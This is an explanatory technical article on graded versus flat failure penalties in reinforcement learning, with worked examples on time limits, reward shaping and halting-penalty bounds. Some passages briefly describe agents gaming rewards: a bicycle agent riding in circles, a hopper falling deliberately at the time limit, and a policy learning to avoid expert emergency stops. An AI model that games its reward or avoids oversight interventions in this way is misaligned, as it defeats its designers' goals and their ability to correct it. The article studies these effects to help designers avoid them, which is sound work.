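# Graded penalties for failure in reinforcement learning: why retryable failures are penalised less than halting ones

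## Episodes, undiscounted returns and two kinds of failure

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an *agent* tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns higher totals. Engineers use it to train walking robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models that write code or operate software tools. The designer influences what the agent learns by choosing the rewards, and a negative reward works as a penalty.

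Graded penalties vary in size with the kind of failure. A failure that ends the attempt receives a large penalty, and a failure after which the agent can try again receives a small one. The alternative is a flat penalty, which is the same for every failure. The choice affects which behaviour earns the most reward, and so what the agent learns. Adding such penalties to the task's own rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping.

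### Rewards, returns and discounting

The Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking*, a standard teaching problem, has all the basic parts. A player crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the goal in the bottom-right, and a cliff fills the ten cells in between. The *state* is everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next, which here is the player's current cell. Each move up, right, down or left is an *action*. Every move gives a *reward* of −1, except a move into the cliff, which gives −100 and returns the player to the start. An *episode* is one run of the task from a start state to an ending, and here it ends only when the player reaches the goal.

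A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. One policy can produce different returns on different runs, because the policy or the environment may be random. In a slippery version of the cliff, for example, the player sometimes slides sideways. The *value* of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onward. The value of an action is the average return from taking it and then following the policy.

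Many formulations of reinforcement learning discount later rewards. They multiply each reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so that distant rewards shrink towards nothing. The *undiscounted return* leaves the factor out and is a plain sum:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

where T is the last step of the episode. The textbook cliff task is undiscounted, as R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* notes (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards).

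Without discounting, a penalty lowers the return by the same amount whenever it occurs. The shortest safe route past the cliff takes 13 moves, one up, eleven to the right and one down, for a return of −13. A player who steps off the edge on the first move and then takes that route finishes with −113. A player who walks nine moves along the edge, falls on the tenth and then takes the safe route finishes with −122. The late fall still subtracts 100, and the extra 9 comes from the moves it wasted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fall on the tenth move would lower the return measured from the start by only about 39, and an agent would have some reason to delay a fall instead of avoiding it.

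Without discounting, small penalties also add up without limit, so even a tiny penalty for each retry matters if the agent retries often enough. At −1 per move, a hundred wasted moves lower the return as much as one fall, and a thousand lower it as much as ten falls. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of −1 rewards sums to −10, so wandering around the grid for ever would lower the return only a tenth as much as an immediate fall.

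An undiscounted return may not be well defined if an episode can go on forever. Undiscounted tasks with a final state are called *stochastic shortest path problems*, and a policy is *proper* if it reaches the final state with probability 1 from every state. The usual assumptions, given in *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026), are that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has a value of minus infinity from some state. Under these assumptions, a 1991 theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis guarantees that some optimal policy is proper. According to *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (2026), this condition relaxed an earlier requirement that no task mix positive and negative rewards, which would have excluded tasks that reward success and penalise failure.

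Never finishing must be penalised. If failed attempts carry no penalty, an agent that repeats a failing action forever gets a return of 0, which is better than stopping with any penalty. With a positive penalty on each attempt, however small, the return from the same loop falls to minus infinity. But the theorem guarantees only that the episode ends. All endings are the same final state in the mathematics, so a policy that gives up on the first move is just as proper as one that always succeeds.

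### Halting and retryable failures

A *halting failure* ends the episode without success. After a *retryable failure*, the episode continues and the agent can try again. The designer subtracts H from the return for a halting failure and c for a retryable failure. The penalty is flat if H = c and graded if H > c.

Both kinds of failure occur in robotics. A robot arm that closes its gripper on empty air can open it and reach again, but a fall often ends a walking robot's run. In the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker*, a simulated two-legged robot loses 100 points for falling, and the episode ends when its hull touches the ground.

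In programming, an agent cannot continue after a crash that kills the process it works in, but after a failed unit test it gets a report and can edit the code and run the test again.

The third pair concerns language-model agents, which work through a task by issuing commands or calling software tools. Such an agent can give up by declaring its work over, which ends the run. If it instead writes a malformed tool call, such as one with a missing bracket, the surrounding software normally returns an error message and lets it try again. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes this split in the control code of a small coding agent. Badly formatted output or a command that takes too long adds an error message to the conversation, and the loop continues. A submission ends the run, as does reaching the limit on cost or steps. The software recognises a submission by a marker in the command's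 output, so a wrong answer with the marker presumably ends the run too, which would make it a halting failure.

Whether a failure is retryable or halting depends on what the environment allows next, and how bad the failure looks is a poor guide. Falling off the cliff in *Cliff Walking* looks fatal and is penalised a hundred times as heavily as an ordinary step, but it is retryable because the player returns to the start and can try again. In the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a player who steps into a hole in the ice receives a reward of 0, the same as for a step on solid ice, but the episode ends. The hole is therefore a halting failure with H = 0, though the player still loses the chance to earn the +1 at the goal. Any halting failure takes away whatever the agent could have earned afterwards, and H comes on top of that loss.

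A designer can change whether a failure ends the episode without changing the simulated physics. The Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, another simulated two-legged robot, has a setting named `terminate_when_unhealthy`, which is on by default and ends the episode when the torso drops too low or tilts too far. With the setting off, only the limit of 1,000 steps ends the episode, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation for an older version. The same fall can therefore end the episode or leave the robot on the floor with most of its time remaining. The robot can then try again only if it can get up. An agent that can no longer reach success has effectively halted, even though the episode continues.

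### Time limits

Experiments cannot run for ever, so most training set-ups also cut episodes off after some number of steps. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the software library that contains the environments above, calls an ending a *termination* when it depends on the state the agent has reached and a *truncation* when time has run out.

Learning algorithms have to treat these endings differently. No reward can follow a termination, so the value of the future is exactly 0. After a truncation, the agent could have kept collecting rewards, so the algorithm should use its own estimate of the last state's value. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent loses no reward when the car is about to crash just beyond the line. If it counts as a truncation, the agent learns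 to drive as though the race continued, so it gives up some reward during the race but keeps the car safer near the end.

A time limit is therefore not a failure of either kind. If a run reaches its step limit after forty failed tests, it contains forty retryable failures and no halting one, and its total penalty is 40c. If the designer also penalises running out of time, the limit becomes part of the task and the agent needs to know how much time remains. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues for giving the agent that information. In a small grid task with two goals, an agent that knew the remaining time learned to stay where it was when it could not reach either goal in time. Close to such a limit, a retryable failure becomes much like a halting one, because too few steps remain for another try.

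Programmers often get this wrong. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four search results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the two endings correctly (DQN is a widely used algorithm that learns the values of actions). The mistake can do damage because a termination acts as a penalty even when H is zero. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a case from robot learning in which an expert could trigger an emergency stop during fine-tuning. When the training code marked each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the reward added by the fine-tuning was zero throughout. The researchers marked the stops as truncations instead.

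In classic reinforcement learning the environment usually decides when an episode ends, but a language model ends its own response by producing a special end token, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. The policy therefore partly determines the length of the episode, and the model can always stop early. Designers can also discourage long responses. ThinkPrune, a training method covered in that survey, gives zero reward to any response that exceeds a set number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), and tightens the limit from round to round. Exceeding the limit is then a halting failure with H = 0.

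### A running example

Consider an agent with one task, such as repairing a program, and three possible actions on every turn. The careful action rarely succeeds but never does lasting harm. The risky action succeeds more often but sometimes crashes everything. The third action is to quit.

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Reward | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Success | 0.2 | +1 | Ends |
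| Careful | Retryable failure | 0.8 | −c | Goes on |
| Risky | Success | 0.5 | +1 | Ends |
| Risky | Crash | 0.1 | −H | Ends |
| Risky | Retryable failure | 0.4 | −c | Goes on |
| Quit | Gives up | 1 | −H | Ends |

Crashing and quitting carry the same penalty because both leave the task undone with no way to resume it. After a retryable failure, the agent is back where it was, with the same three actions and the same odds. This is a simplification, since a real coding agent often learns something useful from an error message. Episodes have no time limit, and returns are not discounted. Every policy still finishes with probability 1, because each careful attempt has a 0.2 chance of ending the episode, each risky attempt has a 0.6 chance, and quitting ends it at once. Expected returns are therefore finite.

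To put numbers on an episode, let c be 0.1 and H be 2. Suppose the agent tries the careful action and fails, tries it again and fails again, then takes the risky action and succeeds. The return is

−0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.8,

or 1 − 2c in general. Had the risky action crashed, the return would have been −2c − H, which is −2.2. Quitting after the two failures would have produced the same −2.2. Under a flat penalty of 0.1 the episode with the crash would have cost only 0.3 in all.

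Given those three choices, two failures followed by success have probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32, and two failures followed by a crash have probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064. The value of a policy is the average return over all the episodes it can produce, each weighted by its probability.

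## How unequal penalties change the best policy

### Trying or quitting

Averaging over every possible episode is easy when a retryable failure leaves the agent's prospects unchanged, as in the running example, even though the agent can fail any number of times before it succeeds.

Suppose an action succeeds with probability p, never crashes, and otherwise fails in a way that allows another try. Let V be the value of repeating it until it works. The first attempt either earns +1 and ends the episode, or loses c and leaves the agent with V again:

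V = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (V − c).

Moving the V terms to one side gives pV = p − c(1 − p), and therefore

V = 1 − c(1 − p)/p.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before the first success. It is 1 for an action that works half the time and 99 for one that works one time in a hundred. The value V is the reward for success, 1, minus c times this number. If c is zero, V equals 1 for any p above zero, so an action that works one time in a thousand has the same value as one that works half the time. A retry penalty gives the agent a reason to finish sooner.

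Quitting has the value −H. Trying is better when 1 − c(1 − p)/p > −H. Multiplying both sides by p and collecting terms gives

p > c/(c + 1 + H).

With H = 1 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05. Raising c to 1 makes the penalty flat and raises the threshold to one third. If each attempt at a task has a one in ten chance of success, which lies between these thresholds, the best policy is to keep trying under the graded penalties but give up at once under the flat one.

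A smaller flat penalty would also keep the agent trying. With a penalty of 0.1 for every failure, the threshold is 0.1/1.2, or about 0.08. Increasing a flat penalty works against this by raising the threshold, which is 10/21 at a penalty of 10 and approaches one half as the penalty grows. If the designer holds c fixed and increases only H, the threshold falls towards zero.

Earlier failures don't affect whether the agent should try again or quit. An agent that has failed ten times has lost 10c whichever it does, so if p has not changed, the better choice is the same as it was on the first turn. The best policy in this simple model is therefore either to quit on the first turn or never to quit. If p is exactly zero, trying forever has a value of minus infinity, so quitting is better however large H is.

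### Careful or risky

In the running example, the careful action has p = 0.2 and never crashes, so the formula gives it a value of 1 − 4c. The risky action needs one more term, for the crash:

V = 0.5 − 0.1H + 0.4(V − c).

Solving for V gives 5/6 − (2/3)c − H/6. On average, out of every six episodes under this policy, five end in success and one ends in a crash, with four retryable failures in total. The value of quitting is still −H.

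These three values are enough to find the best policy. Since the agent faces the same choice on every turn, no sequence or random mixture of actions can beat repeating the best single action.

Subtracting the risky value from the careful one leaves (1 + H)/6 − (10/3)c. Careful is therefore better than risky when

H > 20c − 1.

The 20 is the number of extra retryable failures for each crash avoided. Switching from risky to careful adds 10/3 retryable failures on average and removes a one in six chance of a crash. Each crash loses H and the success worth 1 that the agent could still have reached, so the switch is worthwhile if 1 + H exceeds 20c.

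Under a flat penalty, H equals c, and the condition becomes c < 1/19, or about 0.053. A flat penalty of 0.05 keeps the careful policy slightly ahead, at 0.80 against 0.79. If the designer doubles the penalty to 0.1 to discourage crashes, the careful policy drops to 0.60 and the risky one only to 0.75. The best policy is then the risky one, which crashes in a sixth of its episodes, rather than the careful one, which never crashes.

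This happens because the careful policy fails more often. It averages four penalties per episode, all for harmless failures, while the risky policy averages five sixths of a penalty, including those for crashes. Raising a flat penalty therefore lowers the careful policy's value almost five times as fast as the risky policy's. A flat penalty even gives crashing an advantage, because a crash prevents any further penalties.

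| c | H | Careful | Risky | Quit | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | Careful |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.05 | Careful |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.10 | Risky |
| 1 | 1 | −3.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | Risky |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.00 | Careful and risky tie |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | −2.00 | Careful |
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.00 | 0.17 | −2.00 | Risky |
| 0.5 | 10 | −1.00 | −1.17 | −10.00 | Careful |
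| 2 | 0.1 | −7.00 | −0.52 | −0.10 | Quit |

With no penalties, the careful policy is best because a crash forfeits a success. It remains best without a halting penalty H as long as the retry penalty c is below 0.05, so H is needed only once the designer raises c to that level. The retry penalty makes the agent hurry, and H stops it from risking crashes to save time.

Penalising crashes more than retries does not guarantee that the careful policy is best. With c = 0.5 and H = 2, a crash is penalised four times as much as a retry, yet the risky policy is still better by a wide margin. The ratio of the two penalties does not determine the best policy either. Careful is best at c = 0.1 and H = 1.5, but risky is best at c = 1 and H = 15, where the ratio is the same. Multiplying every reward in a task by the same positive number never changes the best policy (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022,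 *Calculus on MDPs*), but here the penalties grew tenfold while the reward for success stayed at 1.

Quitting is best only when H is below 0.8c − 1, which is impossible if H is at least c. This result assumes that the risky action is available. If the designer blocks it for safety and keeps a flat penalty of 1, the remaining choice is between the careful action, worth −3, and quitting, worth −1, so the best policy is to quit without doing anything.

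Legal writers made a similar argument long before reinforcement learning existed. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian jurist, observed in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that if two crimes of unequal harm carry equal punishments, nothing deters people from the worse one when they stand to gain more from it. Jeremy Bentham made this a rule for legislators: where two offences compete, the punishment for the greater should be enough to make a person prefer the lesser. The economist George Stigler, usually credited with the term *marginal deterrence*, illustrated the idea in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) with a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars and may as well steal five thousand. But Beccaria's criminal chooses between one small crime and one large one, whereas an agent may have to commit the small offence many times to avoid the large one. Equal penalties then encourage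 the agent to crash, because a single crash carries a smaller total penalty than many small failures.

### A constant reward or penalty for every step

Many tasks also add or subtract a fixed amount on every step, such as the −1 per move in *Cliff Walking*. If all episodes had the same length, this would change every return equally and not affect the best policy. When lengths differ, a step penalty favours policies that finish early, and a step reward favours policies that prolong the episode.

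In the running example, the careful policy takes five turns on average, the risky one takes 5/3 and quitting takes one. If every turn carries an extra penalty d, the careful policy beats the risky one when H > 20(c + d) − 1. The step penalty therefore has the same effect on this comparison as a larger retry penalty. With c = 0.1, a step penalty of 0.05 raises the threshold for H from 1 to 2.

Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, works through a well-known grid problem in which the step reward is the only thing that varies. A robot moves around a grid of three rows and four columns with a wall in one cell. One exit is worth +1 and another is worth −1, which makes the second a halting failure with H = 1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. The best policy changes with the reward for entering any other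 cell:

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for ever |
| Between −0.0221 and 0 | Head for +1 and take no risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take the longer, safer route, with a small risk near the end |
| Between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and accept the risk of −1 |
| Below −1.6284 | From most cells, go to the nearest exit, even if it is −1 |

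In the second case, a robot in the open cell beside the −1 exit drives into the wall on the opposite side. It stays put with probability 0.8 and slips up or down, away from danger, with probability 0.2. These are the same odds as for the careful action, and the robot needs five attempts on average to get out. With a step penalty of 0.04, waiting adds too much penalty, and the best move is to go directly towards the +1 side, despite a 0.1 chance of slipping into the −1 exit. Raising the penalty for ordinary steps, with the exit rewards unchanged, is enough to make the robot first cautious, then bold, and finally willing to fail on purpose.

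Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, used the same grid to count how many reward schemes lead to one chosen policy. They drew about 10 million schemes at random, with a separate reward between −1 and 1 for each state, and only 5,000 made the chosen policy the best one. Setting just a step penalty, a goal reward and a failure penalty is much easier, and more than one combination works. For example, −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1 lead to the same policy as the usual −0.04, +1 and −1. Dividing the first scheme by 0.6119 to make the goal worth 1 gives a step penalty of about 0.036 and a failure penalty of about 1.63. In this grid, a designer can therefore increase the halting penalty by more than half without changing the best policy.

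A positive reward per step has the opposite danger. If each turn earns b, the value of repeating an action without crashes becomes

V = 1 + c + (b − c)/p.

While b is smaller than c, a higher success probability p gives a higher value, as it should. When b equals c, p makes no difference. Once b exceeds c, the value rises as p falls, so the best policy is to choose the action least likely to finish the task. With c = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an action that succeeds one time in five has a value of 1.6, and one that succeeds one time in a hundred has a value of 11.1.

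The test suite *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tasks that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode. The best policy is to keep alternating if all rewards are +1, and to leave at once if they are all −1. The tasks are meant to expose learning algorithms that favour early or late endings regardless of what the task requires.

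Such a bias appears in imitation learning, where the reward comes from a classifier that scores how closely each step resembles an expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analyses a task in which the expert reaches a goal in two steps. One common reward formula, which is never negative, gives about 0.3 for the expert's first step, about 0.48 for the second, and almost nothing for a step backwards. Without discounting, the expert's route earns 0.78, while going forward, back, forward again and then to the goal earns 1.08. Each repeat of the detour adds another 0.3. Another common formula gives only negative rewards, so it favours early endings and works badly in tasks where the agent is supposed to survive. The paper corrects both biases by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of fixing it at zero.

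Trained agents sometimes settle for a step reward even when they could earn more. In one undiscounted experiment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated robot that received a bonus for staying alive learned to hold its position, which secured the bonus but gave up the larger rewards for moving forward. A one-off bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate in this way, though *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that it can still change which episodes score best.

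Large step penalties can also lead to bad endings when a task has several ways to finish. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes agents biased towards the shortest path out of the episode, leaving the task undone. In the running example, quitting is the shortest path because it needs only one turn, so a large enough d gives it the highest value of the three.

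### How to score a timeout

Suppose training stops each episode after five attempts. The careful policy then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, and has about 2.69 retryable failures on average. With c = 0.1 and no penalty for running out of time, its value is about 0.67 − 0.27 = 0.40, compared with 0.60 without a limit. It times out with probability 0.33, so a timeout penalty of 1 reduces its value to about 0.08.

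If the training code treats the limit as a truncation instead, the correct estimate of the value after the fifth failure is 0.60. The policy has a 0.33 chance of getting that far, so this adds 0.20 and brings the total back to 0.60. The same policy, with the same penalties for failure, can therefore be worth 0.60, 0.40 or 0.08 depending on how the designer scores the timeout.

The best policy changes too. Let H be 2, which makes careful the better action when time is unlimited, and let the agent know how many attempts remain. Write W for the value of whatever follows another retryable failure. Then

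careful: 0.2 + 0.8(W − 0.1) = 0.12 + 0.8W

risky: 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.4(W − 0.1) = 0.26 + 0.4W

The careful action is better only if W is above 0.35. A retryable failure carries a penalty of 0.1 whichever action led to it, but the careful action produces twice as many of these failures, so its value depends more on what happens after a failure.

Working backwards from the limit gives the values. If a timeout is free, W is 0 on the last attempt, so the risky action is better and is worth 0.26. With two attempts left, W is 0.26, and the risky action is again better, with a value of 0.364. With three attempts left, W is therefore 0.364, which is just above 0.35, so the agent does best to be careful with three or more attempts left. A timeout penalty of 1 makes W equal to −1 on the last attempt, and the values stay below 0.35 for longer.

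| Scoring of the timeout | Value of five careful attempts | Best plan for five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ending with no penalty | 0.40 | Careful up to three times, then risky |
| Ending with a penalty of 1 | 0.08 | Careful once, then risky |
| Truncation, with 0.60 for what could follow | 0.60 | Careful every time |

In this example, a timeout penalty intended to stop the agent from wasting time makes it abandon the careful action after a single failure and risk a crash on up to four attempts.

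*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* describes a task with almost the same choice. A car waits behind a slow queue, nine slots from an exit that is worth 1. At each step, staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 chance of a collision that ends the episode. There are no penalties, so without a time limit the best policy is always to stay in the queue, because the car will eventually reach the exit. With only nine steps left, the car reaches the exit with probability 0.5⁹, about 0.2 per cent, if it stays in the queue, and 0.8⁹, about 13 per cent, if it overtakes every time. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to switch between the two actions at the right moments. Agents without that information learned various worse policies, depending on the random seed.

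The same researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as possible within a fixed time. When it could observe the clock, it threw itself forward in the last moments and fell. The fall did not reduce its reward, as with the racing car's crash just beyond the finish line. To prevent this, a designer could add a separate penalty for falling or treat the time limit as a truncation.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

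All the changes described so far can alter the best policy. Graded penalties therefore differ from potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing which policy is best.

It was needed because simpler methods had failed. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm reported on an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the same problem in a row of positions with a goal at one end. Every step gives −1, the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth for ever is better than reaching the goal.

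The remedy is to subtract 3 for each step in the wrong direction, so that going back and forth earns −2, exactly as it did before the designer intervened. More generally, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. On a move from s to s′ the agent receives the additional reward

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

or γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) if later rewards are discounted by a factor γ. A state closer to the goal would normally have a higher potential. The agent then gains when it moves closer and loses the same amount when it moves away.

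Over a whole undiscounted episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, … s_N, each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. They all cancel, and the shaped return is

G + Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Jenner and colleagues compare this with lifting a weight, where the energy needed depends on the starting and final heights but not on the path between them. Shaping rewards must therefore sum to zero over any route that returns to its starting state. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) use this as the intuition for the whole method, since an agent cannot gain shaping reward by going in circles.

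Φ(s₀) cannot affect which policy is best because the starting state does not depend on the policy, but the potential of the final state can. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, an undiscounted agent that starts from a potential of 0 gets 1,000 for the first ending and 110 for the second. The shaping reverses the best policy even though it has the correct potential-based form. This happens for every γ above 10/99, so only extreme discounting prevents it.

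Dropping the shaping reward on the last move does not solve this, because the states just before the two endings may also have different potentials. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero at whatever state the episode stops in, even if a time limit stopped it. The shaping reward on the last move then cancels the potential the agent has built up, so shaping changes the return of every episode from a given starting state by the same −Φ(s₀). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a slightly more general condition, that the potential remaining at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting the potential to zero at every ending is the standard way to ensure this.

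Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace an earlier version of the result to Porteus in 1975. In the proof Klassen presents, shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. A nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an algorithm that learns action values makes the same updates without shaping if its initial estimates are suitably adjusted. Potential-based shaping can therefore give the agent a better first guess about the task without changing it.

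### Why graded penalties change the task

Could the penalties c and H be potential-based shaping under another name? In the running example, let s be the state in which the agent makes its choices. After a retryable failure the agent is in s again, so the shaping reward would have to be

Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0.

But the agent receives −c, so c would have to be zero.

If the potential is zero at every ending, potential-based shaping must add −Φ(s) to each move from s to an ending, whether that ending is a success, a crash or a decision to quit. Graded penalties add 0 to a success and −H to a crash, which are equal only if H is zero. Penalties in this task are therefore potential-based only if they are all zero. A flat penalty is not potential-based either, for the same reasons.

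Giving the crash a lower potential than the success would avoid the second step, but it would lose potential-based shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The difference of potentials would equal −H for a crash and 0 for a success, as intended. However, in Grześ's example, unequal potentials at the endings reversed the best policy.

Potential-based shaping would cancel the failure penalties by the end of an episode even if the agent never returned to exactly the same state. Real agents seldom do return to the same state. A coding agent, for example, has one more error message in its context after a failed test, and the state could include a count of past failures. The designer could then lower the potential by c with each failure, which would give a shaping reward of −c. But the potential must be zero at the end. After three failures it would be 3c below its starting level,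 so the last move would return 3c to the agent, whether the episode ended in a crash or a success.

Potential-based shaping changes the return of every episode from a given start by the same amount. Graded penalties leave the return of an immediate success unchanged, but lower the return of a success after one retry by c and that of an immediate crash by H. If a task allows episodes from the same start to incur different penalties, no choice of potentials can reproduce those penalties, however the designer describes the task's states.

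Graded penalties can leave the best policy unchanged. In the running example, careful is best with no penalties and still best with c = 0.1 and H = 2. But the designer no longer has a guarantee of this. As Jenner and colleagues explain, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policies whatever the probabilities of moving between states. Jenner and colleagues showed that, for discounted tasks, this remains true even if the guarantee has to cover a much smaller range of probabilities. In a single task, however, other changes can also preserve the best policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all of them. Whether a given c and H are among them depends on how often each action succeeds and how often it crashes. The designer may not know these rates, and they change as the agent improves.

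Often the designer wants the penalty to change the best policy. If the task's only reward is +1 for success, a policy that needs a thousand attempts is as good as one that needs two. A designer who sets c above zero is deliberately changing the objective so that the second policy is better. Calling this "reward shaping" can hide the change. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) at one point defines reward shaping as modification that does not alter the best policy. Under that definition, graded penalties would count as reward engineering, the design of the reward function itself.

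Discounting makes potential-based shaping easier to mistake for graded penalties. With γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = 1, a retryable failure that returns to s receives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and a crash receives 0 − 1 = −1. These values match penalties of c = 0.1 and H = 1, but a success also receives −1, so the shaping doesn't favour one ending over another. With negative potentials the signs reverse. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation agent that receives a small bonus whenever it turns on the spot or bumps into a wall, with larger bonuses further from the goal. The bonuses don't change the best policy, because they cancel against the other shaping rewards over a whole discounted episode. A learning algorithm that works from individual steps or short sequences may still respond to them before the agent has found that policy.

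## How large the halting penalty has to be

### Ranking whole episodes

A designer may want every episode that avoids a halting failure to outscore every episode that contains one. Suppose at most N retryable failures fit into an episode, and the task's own rewards add up to somewhere between r_min and r_max. The worst episode without a halting failure returns r_min − Nc. The best episode with one returns r_max − H, since the agent may collect the full task reward and make no other mistakes before it fails. The ranking therefore holds whenever

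H > Nc + (r_max − r_min).

With five attempts, c = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for success, the right-hand side is 1.5. A smaller penalty is enough in the running example, because an episode that ends in a crash never earns the success reward. The worst episode without a crash has five failures and a timeout, which returns −0.5 if the timeout carries no penalty. An immediate crash returns −H, so any H above 0.5 is enough. For a walking robot that earns reward for every metre before it falls, the penalty has to satisfy the full bound.

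If every action has a certain outcome, choosing a policy amounts to choosing an episode, and a ranking of episodes is also a ranking of policies. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, build a whole hierarchy of penalties on this. They train agents to reach some labelled regions of a map while keeping out of others, and then combine the learned policies to follow new instructions, such as going to the nearest sphere that isn't purple. An agent that passes through a wrong region can carry on, but one that stops there has failed for good. Each level of penalty is a multiple C of a lower one:

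| Event | Penalty | If a step loses 0.1 and C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | r | 0.1 |
| Passing through an unwanted region | C × r | 2 |
| Passing through a forbidden region | C² × r | 40 |
| Ending in the target region when it is wrong for the task | C² × r | 40 |
| Ending anywhere else | C³ × r | 800 |

The multiplier C has to be at least the number of steps in the longest detour the agent could need to avoid unwanted regions. The total penalty for such a detour is then no larger than the penalty for one pass through an unwanted region. Similarly, even a path that passes through an unwanted region on every step has a total penalty of at most C × C × r, which is the penalty for ending in the wrong place. This is the same condition as the one on H and Nc, with C as the largest number of small failures in a sensible path.

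Leahy and colleagues' proof uses undiscounted sums and assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. They expect that assumption to be easy to relax in practice, and report that a smaller multiplier often works. They found that the penalties made training harder, so in their experiments with neural networks they added the penalties only once the agent could reach its goals.

Chance makes it harder to say which policy is better. Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward* (2024), consider tasks with goals and obstacles, both of which end the episode. Without chance, they can rank all outcomes: any goal is better than any obstacle, an earlier goal is better than a later one, and a later obstacle is better than an earlier one. With chance, they leave open questions such as whether an extra 5 per cent chance of reaching the goal is worth an extra 8 per cent chance of hitting an obstacle.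 They count one policy as better only if, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on at least one of these measures.

By this standard, quitting in the running example is worse than the careful action, but the careful and risky policies cannot be ranked against each other, because the careful policy never crashes and the risky one is more likely to have succeeded by any given attempt up to the eighth. A designer who wants one of these two policies still has to choose how heavily to penalise crashes.

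Zhou and colleagues do give a rule that rules out policies that are worse in this sense. If later rewards are discounted by γ, the rewards for the three kinds of state should satisfy

r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the return from wandering among ordinary states forever. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1 per ordinary step, it is −1, so hitting an obstacle must carry a penalty above 1. Putting the three rewards in the right order is not enough. The researchers drew 1,000 random reward schemes for the grid with two exits, all with the bad exit lowest and the goal highest, and 90.5 per cent of them led to a policy that another policy beat on both counts. Their rule has no undiscounted version, because 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A limit of N attempts can take its place, and the comparison is then again between H and Nc.

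### The price of a crash

Let T be the average task reward under a policy, minus its retry penalties, and let q be the probability that an episode ends in a halting failure. The value of the policy is T − Hq. A safer policy A is then better than a riskier policy B when

H(q_B − q_A) > T_B − T_A.

H is therefore the amount of reward that offsets one crash. At H = 2, raising the crash probability by one percentage point is worthwhile if it adds more than 0.02 in reward. The careful and risky policies tied at c = 0.1 and H = 1 because the risky one gains 1/6 in T and crashes in 1/6 of its episodes.

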